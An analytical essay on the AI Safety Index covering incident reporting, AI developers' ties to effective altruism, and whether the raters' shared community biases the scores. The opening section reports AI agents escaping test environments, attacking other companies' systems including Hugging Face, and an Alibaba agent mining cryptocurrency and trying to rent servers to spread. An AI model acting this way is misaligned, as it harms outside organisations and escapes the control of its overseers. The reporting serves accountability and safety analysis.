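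Outsiders exposed the Grok images, while OpenAI chose to publish its 19 cases. A company that monitors its agents closely and reports what it finds will have a longer list of incidents than one that does neither, even if their agents behave equally badly. Publishing an incident can also raise or lower a company's index score, since reviewers give credit for reporting but can mark the company down for the incident itself.

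OpenAI does not catch every incident either. In July 2026, one of its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Gleave saw this mainly as a failure of monitoring, since OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards against hacking for the test. If Hugging Face had been less alert, the incident might have gone unrecorded for much longer.

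Similar incidents happened across the index's groups. According to Last Week in AI, four developers had models get onto the open internet in July and August from tests that should have contained them. The four were Meta, Moonshot AI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and models from three of them attacked other companies' systems. The developers with the most capable models may be more exposed to such failures because their agents are better at escaping test environments. Gleave estimated that other developers were only three to six months behind.

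Companies with good grades have also faced serious allegations of harm to people. The Future of Life Institute noted wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI and Google alleging that their chatbots had encouraged users to harm themselves. It also cited reports linking Anthropic's technology to a military strike on a school that reportedly killed around 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that a human had made the final decision. None of these counts adjusts for the number of users, and more users means more chances for harm.

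MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) points out that incident reporting has helped make aviation, healthcare and nuclear power safer. Incident reports would help compare AI companies only if the companies reported the same kinds of event and looked for them equally hard. Chinese companies report incidents mainly to the authorities, so the public record may be missing many of them. In one case that became public, ROME, an Alibaba agent, mined cryptocurrency without permission and tried to rent servers elsewhere. Gleave thought this was arguably more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face, because the agent seemed to be acquiring resources and trying to spread.

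## How strong are each developer's ties to effective altruism?

Anthropic has by far the strongest documented ties to effective altruism of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index. OpenAI had strong ties between 2017 and 2023 but has since lost most of them. Google DeepMind has some, mostly among its safety researchers. xAI and Meta are awkward cases because both have links to the movement or to people close to it. Mistral and the three Chinese companies have no publicly documented ties.

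### Five signs of EA presence

A fair measure of EA presence has to leave out both safety grades and mere worry about AI. That leaves five signs that anyone can look for in public records:

- Founders or leaders who have publicly joined the movement or worked for its organizations. One way of joining is the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate at least 10% of one's income to effective charities.
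- Early money from the movement's main funders.
- Board members and advisers from EA organizations, or from groups that EA funders support.
- Safety staff who came from such organizations or who take part in EA events.
- Research partners, such as outside testers, with roots in the movement or money from its funders.

In the table, "documented" means a specific person, payment or job appears in the public record. "Disputed" means the facts are fairly clear, but people could reasonably disagree about whether they count as a tie to EA. "Unknown" means there is no good public evidence either way.

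| Company | Founders and leaders | Early money | Board and advisers | Safety staff | Research partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Documented | Documented | Documented, mostly past | Documented | Documented |
| OpenAI | Disputed | Documented | Documented, until 2023 | Documented, many since departed | Documented |
| Google DeepMind | Disputed | Disputed | Unknown | Documented | Documented |
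| xAI | Disputed | Unknown | Documented | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mistral | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Z.ai | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Alibaba Cloud | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The first three signs are the most useful for testing the EA-presence explanation because they mostly predate the ratings. Safety staff and research partners are less useful because they overlap with what the index rewards. A company that hires many safety researchers will get credit for their work, and some of them will probably be effective altruists, since the movement has trained many people in the field.

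The entries also depend on how much scrutiny each developer has received. Journalists have spent years investigating Anthropic's links to EA, but hardly anyone has looked for any at Alibaba Cloud. An "unknown" for a Chinese company is therefore weaker evidence that it has no ties than an "unknown" for Meta.

According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta Superintelligence Labs combined. This is only a rough measure of ties to EA, because three of the Anthropic employees were recruiters, the location suited a San Francisco company better than London-based Google DeepMind, and the combined figure hides any difference between OpenAI and Meta. Still, Anthropic is much smaller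 than Google or Meta, so size doesn't easily explain the gap.

### Anthropic

Two of Anthropic's founders were interested in effective altruism's central question long before they started the company. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, recounts that Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer, and Dario Amodei spent a car journey as doctoral students discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. All seven co-founders have since said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at Anthropic's November 2026 stock market listing price.

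Specific affiliations are better evidence of ties to EA than large pledges, which rich people outside EA also make. Transformer reports that Amodei, his Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, have signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, published a post in 2019 explaining why he identified as an effective altruist.

Holden Karnofsky is probably the most important individual link to effective altruism. He co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has long been the movement's largest funder. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

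Karnofsky, one of EA's best-known figures, then led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's frontier safety framework, a document that the raters grade. This link between EA and the ratings is about as direct as any that could support the EA-presence explanation. But the rewrite also dropped the company's pledge to pause training, so EA presence evidently doesn't always lead to stricter promises.

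Money from the effective altruism movement was important to Anthropic at the start. Anthropic (2021) announced a first round of $124 million led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of work on AI risk. Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation with roots in the movement, also invested. Not all of the money came from the movement, since Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was another investor.

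Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then EA's most famous donor, led Anthropic's second funding round. It raised $580 million when the company had about 40 employees. Anthropic listed his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh among the other investors, along with Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. FTX later collapsed, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and the exchange's bankruptcy managers sold its Anthropic shares in 2024.

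These investors' money is now a small share of Anthropic's funding. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total raised at $141 billion, and the first two rounds make up about 0.5% of that. If the investors' influence lasted, it came from deciding which company got the chance to grow.

Effective altruism's role in Anthropic's governance has shrunk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who can elect a majority of the board, began with several trustees from EA circles. They included Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Kanika Bahl, whose charity, Evidence Action, has received GiveWell grants for years. Both have finished their terms, Anthropic said when it appointed a former California Supreme Court judge as a trustee.

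By October 2026, Neil Buddy Shah, the trust's chair and a former managing director of GiveWell, was the only trustee with a clear EA background. The others were the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

The directors chosen by the trust also come from outside the movement. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists them as Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. A fourth seat was vacant. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. He adds that the founders will keep control through a special class of shares and can overrule the trust with the employees'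 support. EA presence at Anthropic now depends mainly on its founders and staff.

Anthropic keeps hiring staff from EA organizations. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving the grant-maker after almost seven years to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model. At Open Philanthropy, he had led a team studying the likely effects of advanced AI.

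Anthropic's leaders play down these ties. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she was not an expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the term and thought it was a bit outdated. Askell told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at the company but that EA was not a theme of the organization. Many effective altruists found these remarks misleading, given who Daniela Amodei's husband is and who funded the company. The founders may have sincerely moved away from the label, especially after Bankman-Fried's disgrace, while the company keeps the ties that the EA-presence explanation depends on.

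### OpenAI

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, EA's largest funder, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. It said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

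OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy first, asking about money for safety research. The two organizations already had close ties. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. It considered OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned" with itself, although it had disagreed with their early emphasis on distributing AI widely.

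The grant, the board seat and the researchers gave OpenAI a strong EA presence, but they aren't enough to call its founders effective altruists. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has criticized the movement, and people dispute whether Elon Musk, another founder, belongs to it.

Many of the people at OpenAI with ties to effective altruism left to found Anthropic, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left with several colleagues around the end of 2020. Karnofsky gave up his OpenAI board seat in 2021. Christiano also left and founded the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR. That team tested both GPT-4 and Claude for dangerous abilities in early 2023, so the two rival companies worked with a research group that came from the same network.

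Two people with EA ties were still on OpenAI's board in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had served on the board of a British charity that housed several EA organizations. They voted for the dismissal, as did Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive without known EA ties. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and D'Angelo kept his.

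Many people in Silicon Valley regard Altman's dismissal as an attempted coup by effective altruists. The directors said he had not been consistently candid with them. Toner later gave examples, including that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI attributed them to a breakdown of trust and found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal.

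The vote needed support from D'Angelo and Sutskever, so a purely EA plot is unlikely. The last directors with clear ties to the movement lost their seats in the aftermath.

Sutskever and Jan Leike then resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the safety team they had led, which it had promised a fifth of its computing power. Leike complained publicly that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic. Several other safety researchers left the same year. The departures removed many of the people through whom effective altruism could have influenced OpenAI, though leaving over safety doesn't make someone an effective altruist, and Sutskever has no known tie to the movement.

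All of this happened before the first edition of the AI Safety Index, so EA can explain OpenAI's place in the top three only if early staff left behind tests, teams and policies that outlasted them. Nobody has shown that this happened, though it is plausible because companies usually keep at least some procedures when staff leave.

### Google DeepMind

DeepMind is older than the term "effective altruism", which a group in Oxford adopted in late 2011. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in London in 2010. Legg was already worried about AI, and in a 2011 interview for LessWrong he named it as the greatest risk of the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen.

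DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference run by the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit focused on the dangers of AI. Tallinn and Musk also invested. All three donated to organizations concerned with AI risk, either before investing or soon after, but only Tallinn became a major funder of the EA network. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which ended any influence the three had as shareholders.

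These connections are to the wider circle that the AI side of EA came from. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, has written that ideas about AI alignment, together with the EA and rationalist communities, played a substantial role in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He said he would feel better about a world in which none of the three existed.

DeepMind's research ties are stronger. In 2016, DeepMind researcher Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote an influential paper on AI systems that humans can safely interrupt. The institute shared offices with EA organizations, and Open Philanthropy listed it as a grantee. DeepMind later hired Allan Dafoe, who had founded the Centre for the Governance of AI at the institute, to work on long-term strategy.

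In 2017 Open Philanthropy saw DeepMind and OpenAI as the two companies that best met its criteria for a close partnership, because both were trying to build transformative AI, did leading research and employed top researchers. It partnered only with OpenAI. There is no sign that DeepMind ever gave an EA organization a formal role in its governance, so its ties to EA are weaker than OpenAI's were in 2017. By 2026 DeepMind may have had stronger ties than OpenAI, because it has kept more of its safety researchers.

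### xAI

Musk helped create the field of AI safety, in which his company xAI now gets poor marks. In 2015 he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for the first large programme of AI safety grants, and Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million to the first round. He spoke at an EA conference that summer. In 2022 he recommended a book by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, and called it "a close match for my philosophy".

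When Musk launched xAI in 2023, Dan Hendrycks became its safety adviser for a salary of one dollar. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. He has credited 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organization, with steering him towards AI safety, but says he is not an advocate of the movement.

xAI does have some EA ties, and its connections through founders and advisers are stronger than those of Mistral or any of the Chinese companies. A defender of the EA-presence explanation could reasonably reply that a sympathetic owner and one outside adviser are different from dozens of employees who write policies, run tests and argue with managers. But that changes the explanation, which would then depend on the number and authority of staff and much less on money and acquaintance.

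Counting only an active safety team as EA presence also risks circular reasoning. The index's reviewers had already marked xAI down for lacking a safety team, so the measure would come close to repeating their grade.

### Meta

Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known scientist, spent years rejecting effective altruism's main argument about AI. LeCun, who founded the company's AI research laboratory in 2013, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that warnings about AI as an existential threat were "complete B.S." He thought systems like ChatGPT lacked basic abilities such as planning and understanding the physical world, so fears that they would escape human control were premature. He also argued that releasing AI openly would make it safer by preventing a few companies from controlling it.

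In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun left to start his own company a few months later.

Wang has no known affiliation with EA, but he was much closer than LeCun to people who work on catastrophic risk. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks and Schmidt. The paper treats advanced AI as a national security threat comparable to nuclear weapons and proposes that states deter each other from reckless attempts to build it. Hendrycks had also advised Scale AI, and his center worked with the company on a widely used test of expert knowledge.

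Meta and xAI are both connected to the same safety researcher. Meta's connection may be one reason for its better grades in July 2026, but the evidence is thin, since writing a paper with someone does not mean adopting his policies. Wang's interest in the subject seems to come more from military competition with China than from charity.

Meta's other link to EA is through Moskovitz, who left the company in 2008. His Facebook fortune funded Open Philanthropy and, through it, much of the AI safety field, but nothing suggests that EA gained any influence over Facebook in return.

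### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, a former DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had both worked at Meta. Ordinary venture capital firms supplied most of the early money for Mistral, the lowest-scoring company in the index. Schmidt, who also funded Anthropic, contributed some of it.

Mensch has compared talk of human-level AI to a religious belief. His company hired from DeepMind, but the index's reviewers saw no sign of DeepMind's safety culture there.

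### China

Unlike Anthropic, the three Chinese developers have no EA funders among their known early backers. Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba Cloud belongs to one of China's largest technology companies.

It would have been difficult for a foreign nonprofit to get involved in China, where since 2017 such groups have needed an official Chinese sponsor and registration with the police to operate. A large foreign grant meant to change how a leading AI company handles safety, like the one to OpenAI, would probably have struck the authorities as an attempt at foreign influence. Labenz heard on his trip that some people in China already see AI safety as a Western trick to slow the country down, though he met nobody who held that view.

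On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz argues that China has no independent nonprofit sector for AI safety like the American one. In the United States, a few people with an unpopular idea need only persuade one rich patron, and Labenz believes nearly the whole American field began this way. Chinese nonprofits need government approval, which restricts them to more conventional work, and Chinese philanthropists prefer causes that everyone already supports.

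Universities do the comparable research instead. Concordia AI's database shows Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rising from a couple a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026. Labenz thinks Chinese universities took up the subject faster than American universities but more slowly than American nonprofits. The work tends to be less speculative and to focus more on reliability and protecting children.

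Concordia is a partial exception to Labenz's rule. Its founder, Brian Tse, describes it in Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* as an independent social enterprise that helps leading Chinese companies develop safety frameworks. Tse was previously a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Oxford group that Dafoe founded, and advised OpenAI on releasing an early model around 2019. He therefore comes from the same network as some of the people at the top three.

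Concordia also sits on national committees that set AI standards and advises government bodies, which few American safety nonprofits would consider part of being independent. Tse doesn't name the companies Concordia has helped, so it's unclear whether Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud is among them.

The small community of expatriate effective altruists no longer makes up most of China's AI safety field. By 2025, according to Cognitive Revolution, Concordia had counted about 31 Chinese groups that had each published several safety papers, mostly in Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong. That much growth must have come mostly from people outside effective altruism.

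Ideas from effective altruism's network have still reached Chinese developers. In July 2026 Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua, where speakers named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI as models. Researchers presented work inspired by METR, Redwood Research and other groups, some of which have received money from EA funders. A Chinese laboratory can read and extend such research without employing any effective altruists, and the five signs don't measure that influence.

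### Concern without membership

Many of the people who take catastrophic AI risk most seriously have never belonged to EA. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in the field, signed it. Yi Zeng in Beijing, who later joined the index's panel, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a dean at Tsinghua, also signed. Most of these people reached their views through their own work on AI.

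The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed, but LeCun did not. Leaders' stated concern therefore separates the top three from Meta about as well as EA presence does. It separates them less well from xAI, because Musk signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

EA can give people who worry about AI safety an organized network. It has funders willing to support speculative research, conferences where companies recruit, and 80,000 Hours, which has advertised jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic despite objections from EA members who think both companies make AI more dangerous. A worried executive without this network would have to find safety researchers some other way.

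Chinese companies may be about to test whether that is possible. Senior leaders at a large Chinese technology company told Labenz emphatically that they cared about catastrophic risks, including biological and nuclear weapons, and that an AI agent sent them a daily report on the American safety debate. A professor he met had published many papers on AI safety but was surprised to learn that Americans compare their estimates of the probability of doom over lunch.

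## Do the raters and their criteria come from the same community as the top scorers?

They largely do. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and has supported both other scorecards. People in and around effective altruism also devised some of the practices the scorecards reward. These ties are a good reason to distrust small differences in the scores, but they do much less to explain why Meta and xAI score so low. Both companies stay far behind the top three even without the domains this community influenced most.

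### The circularity problem

The EA-presence explanation holds that people from effective altruism make a company score better. But suppose people from the same community also set the scoring criteria. Some recommend that companies test models for certain dangers and publish a certain kind of policy. Others join Anthropic and put the recommendations into practice, while their friends write scorecards that check for those practices. Anthropic would then score well partly because of how the scorecards were written. EA presence and safety scores would still be correlated, but this would only show that companies close to the community follow its advice, not that the advice makes AI safer.

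None of this requires favouritism. A fair rater who believes AI systems may escape human control will look for preparations against that, and will mostly find them at companies whose staff share the belief.

Other professions have a similar overlap. Surgeons and hospital inspectors learn the same hygiene rules, but infection rates show whether the rules work. Nobody can check the scorecards this way, because the catastrophes they are meant to prevent haven't happened.

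### Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute

According to Fortune (2020), Tallinn's early investment in DeepMind first made him worry that superhuman AI could destroy the human race. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with the physicist Max Tegmark and three others, and he has been on its board since.

A director of the organization that ranks Anthropic first among AI companies has invested in it. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) describes how his stake made him a billionaire.

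The Future of Life Institute discloses some of this in its *Finances*, which lists Tallinn as a past donor and one of five directors, all under the same conflict-of-interest policy. The institute refuses donations from companies trying to build human-level AI, and names Anthropic and SpaceXAI among them. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who made a major unconditional gift in 2021 and has no role in its decisions. The institute spent $46 million in 2025 and raised little that year, so it funds itself mostly from its endowment and doesn't need Tallinn's money. Open Philanthropy's grants to it, about $1.9 million in all, are small by comparison.

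The outside panel, not Tallinn, assigns the grades. If he had any influence, it would come earlier, when the institute's staff choose the indicators and collect the evidence. There is no public sign that he has tried to influence either step.

His public statements don't favour Anthropic either, and an investor who only wanted to protect his stake would be unlikely to make them. In December 2026 he told the BBC that AI training "needs to stop", according to *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026). He wanted a moratorium that would let people keep using existing models. He cited the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models as a step in the right direction.

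The institute's early history also counts against the idea that its grades simply follow its funding. Elon Musk paid for its first grant programme, and his company, xAI, now has a failing grade.

### Who pays for the other scorecards

Tallinn gives away much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks a group of evaluators to recommend grants and lets him adjust the final amounts. The Future of Life Institute joined him in funding one round (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

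The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists about $34 million in recommended grants, all from Tallinn. At least eight of the recipients have some connection to the ratings or the model tests.

| Recipient | Recommended in 2025 | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $919,000 | Tests how easily attackers can misuse models |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $756,000 | Index reviewer Robert Trager leads its work on international governance |
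| METR | $548,000 | Proposed the idea behind frontier safety frameworks |
| Encode | $516,000 | Index reviewer Sneha Revanur founded and runs it |
| AI Lab Watch | $371,000 | Scorecard |
| SaferAI | $311,000 | Scorecard |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $311,000 | Trager directs it |
| Center for AI Safety | $289,000 | Supplies benchmarks for the index's current harms domain |

These eight recommendations total about $4 million. Some of the money, including most of the sums for FAR.AI, METR and the Centre for the Governance of AI, depends on the recipient finding matching donations elsewhere. Nathan Labenz and Zvi Mowshowitz, two of the best-known commentators on these companies, were among the evaluators who helped direct Tallinn's money.

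SaferAI has not published a full list of its other funders. It described them as institutions and individuals "from the wider AI safety space", according to Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. One of them was Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, who gave SaferAI most of his remaining grantmaking budget and declared no significant relationship with its staff.

SaferAI's staff have more varied backgrounds than its funders. Malcolm Murray, who led its research, spent more than ten years in risk management and was a managing vice president at Gartner, a business research company. Its head of standards worked as an engineer in aviation. Its founder, Siméon Campos, previously co-founded EffiSciences, a French organization that trains people in responsible AI, and is a technical expert for two standards bodies, according to *Siméon Campos*, his profile on an OECD website.

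AI Lab Watch's community is the easiest of the three to identify. Stein-Perlman says on the site's front page that he worries about powerful AI causing "an existential catastrophe". The grant for the site went through Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization that runs LessWrong. He never presented the site as a general measure of corporate responsibility, and one reader objected that even within extreme risks it focused on AI systems escaping control and gave too little weight to biological threats.

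### The index's reviewers

The people who grade companies for the index are a more mixed group than its funders. The Future of Life Institute says it chose the seven reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Trager's and Revanur's employers have each received a grant from a director of the institute, though it is debatable whether that counts as a conflict.

Two other reviewers are longtime allies of the AI safety movement, though neither owes his reputation to it. Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and directs a research center at Berkeley that Open Philanthropy helped launch. David Krueger, a computer scientist in Montreal, initiated the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

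The remaining three have no known ties to effective altruism. Sharon Li works on the reliability of AI systems, and Tegan Maharaj leads a laboratory on ecological risk and responsible AI. Yi Zeng runs a safety institute in Beijing, chairs a committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and serves on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Zeng's membership makes it hard to describe the panel as Californians rating their friends, but all seven members chose careers that involve making AI safer or better regulated. Nobody on the panel represents the view that fears of catastrophe are exaggerated, which is roughly what Mistral's leaders think and what Yann LeCun thought when he was at Meta.

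The reviewers criticise ideas that the top three companies favour. In July 2026 they questioned interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Anthropic is well known for this research. The reviewers also doubted that alignment was enough, because some of the worst harms so far, such as suicides linked to chatbots, may come from models that please their users too well. One reviewer raised the possibility of "safety-washing", in which companies advertise their products as safer than others when the differences in the largest risks are marginal.

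These comments make deliberate favouritism unlikely, but they don't remove the problem of shared criteria. A reviewer can find Anthropic's answer inadequate and still give Anthropic more credit than a company that didn't think the question worth answering.

### How the scorecards depend on each other

Agreement among raters is weaker evidence when they share information. SaferAI gave the Future of Life Institute both its indicators and its underlying evidence on safety frameworks. The institute also uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, adding newer work and companies the list left out.

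If SaferAI had misread a framework, the index's reviewers could easily have repeated the mistake. And if SaferAI had left an important practice out of its criteria, companies would have received no credit for that practice on either scorecard. So Anthropic's first place on all three is weaker evidence than first place in three separate investigations would be.

However, the reviewers assign their own grades, which sometimes differ from SaferAI's. For example, SaferAI's ratings put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but the index's own grades for frameworks in July 2026 had Google DeepMind slightly ahead.

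### Where the criteria come from

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, while it was still part of Paul Christiano's research center. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. Meta and xAI had nothing comparable until February 2025.

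The first three companies to adopt METR's idea are therefore the same three that lead the index. The circularity problem could explain this, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also had the most capable models in 2023, so they may have had the most reason to plan for dangerous ones. The dates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Frameworks also reflect a judgment about which dangers matter. METR found that they most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. NVIDIA's policy covers the first two and adds large-scale unlawful discrimination, a serious harm that earns little credit under criteria designed for catastrophes.

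By a rough count, 14 of the index's 37 indicators deal directly with extreme risks:

- All eight indicators in the safety frameworks and existential safety domains.
- Three on testing for dangerous capabilities, including trials that measure how much a model helps people do harm.
- Three on information sharing, which cover the Seoul commitments, the institute's statement on superintelligence and what leaders say about extreme risks.

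If reviewers weighted the indicators evenly within each domain, these 14 would make up a little under half of the overall score. The rest come largely from other traditions. Software companies offered bug bounties long before superintelligence was a widespread concern, and protections for whistleblowers and personal data developed separately in law.

Existential safety is the domain most open to the charge of circularity. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it, and says it included the domain because prominent researchers consider planning for existential risks urgent. One indicator gives credit for supporting outside safety researchers through mentorships, funding or access to models. Many of those researchers belong to the same network as the raters, so a company can improve its grade by helping the raters' colleagues. Rewarding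 this support is reasonable because outside researchers can find problems that a company would rather not see, but it puts companies with no contacts in the network at a disadvantage.

### Regulators and older industries

Defenders can reply that the criteria have spread far beyond the people who invented them, to institutions outside effective altruism such as the European Commission and the California legislature. The EU's code of practice calls for companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risks.

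Scientific advisers have also taken frameworks seriously. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) treated them as an emerging part of risk management and counted at least 12 companies that had one, more than double the number a year earlier. Representatives of 30 countries gave technical feedback on the report. Its senior advisers included the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of many predictions of catastrophe.

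This support is less independent than it looks. Murray of SaferAI helped to write that report and Russell advised on it. SaferAI helped to draft the EU's code, and Encode, which Revanur runs, co-sponsored SB 53. The same small network has proposed the practices, campaigned for laws that require them and graded companies on them. It still had to persuade legislators, often against the companies' wishes, so the laws are evidence that the ideas convinced outsiders, though not that anyone reached the same conclusions separately.

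A better reply is that many of the criteria are older than the AI safety movement and make sense whatever one thinks about superintelligence. SaferAI borrowed from industries such as aviation and banking, which expect a company to state how much risk it will accept, put a senior executive in charge of that risk, and let auditors check the work.

Anthropic does particularly well on these ordinary requirements. It scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored 0% and no other company exceeded 25%. Anthropic scored about the same as Meta and xAI in the parts about identifying and analysing unusual dangers, where its advantage should be largest if SaferAI favoured it mainly because of shared beliefs about AI.

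The borrowing has limits, because aviation became safer by learning from crashes. Stelling and colleagues argue that AI companies must instead prepare for capabilities that don't exist yet, including models that hide what they can do. Their reasons are that some of the harms might be irreversible and that capabilities might improve suddenly. Those reasons come from the AI safety literature, and a reader who rejects them will think the criteria demand too much. Even readers who accept them can wonder whether a written framework is the best preparation.

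### Scores without the suspect domains

The index's grades allow a more direct test. If the criteria were responsible for the top three's lead, the lead should shrink or disappear without risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety, the domains closest to the AI safety community's ideas.

The table converts the July 2026 letter grades into points. The first column uses only current harms, the domain that depends least on those ideas. The second averages current harms, governance and information sharing, and the third averages the three suspect domains.

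| Company | Current harms alone | Current harms, governance and information sharing | The three suspect domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.7 (B-) | 3.00 | 2.10 |
| OpenAI | 2.0 (C) | 2.23 | 1.97 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0 (C) | 2.13 | 1.77 |
| Z.ai | 1.7 (C-) | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 1.7 (C-) | 1.13 | 0.23 |
| Meta | 0.7 (D-) | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek | 0.7 (D-) | 0.47 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 (F) | 0.33 | 0.57 |
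| Mistral | 0 (F) | 0.23 | 0 |

The figures are approximate and slightly too low, because each letter grade covers a range of scores and the conversion uses the bottom of the range. Averaging the converted scores for all six domains gives totals 0.06 to 0.31 points below the official ones.

On current harms alone, the gap between the top three and the rest mostly disappears. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and their exact scores could be almost equal. Only Anthropic clearly leads them. So OpenAI and Google DeepMind are ahead of these two Chinese companies mostly because of what they have tested, written down and disclosed. A critic who thinks those things matter little could reasonably call the four companies equals.

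The same critic can't blame Meta's and xAI's low overall grades on criteria about speculative future dangers, because both score far below the two Chinese companies on current harms. Meta's grade is less certain than xAI's because the institute had no benchmark results for Meta's newest model. The current-harms domain isn't perfectly neutral. It rewards the labelling that Chinese law requires, and one of its four sets of benchmarks comes from the Center for AI Safety, which belongs to the network in question.

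With governance and information sharing added, the top three lead clearly again. Google DeepMind, the lowest of the three, has 2.13 points, and Alibaba Cloud is next with 1.13. Rounding can't explain this gap. Even if Meta's exact score in each domain were just below the next letter grade, its average would stay under 1.47, and no other company outside the top three could reach that. The order of Meta, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai is uncertain because their possible score ranges overlap.

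So the top three would keep their lead if the index had never graded frameworks, dangerous-capability tests or plans for existential safety. Their lead over Meta and xAI even grows when those domains are gone:

| Gap between group averages, July 2026 | Current harms, governance and information sharing | The three suspect domains |
|---|---|---|
| Top three minus Meta and xAI | 1.74 | 1.16 |
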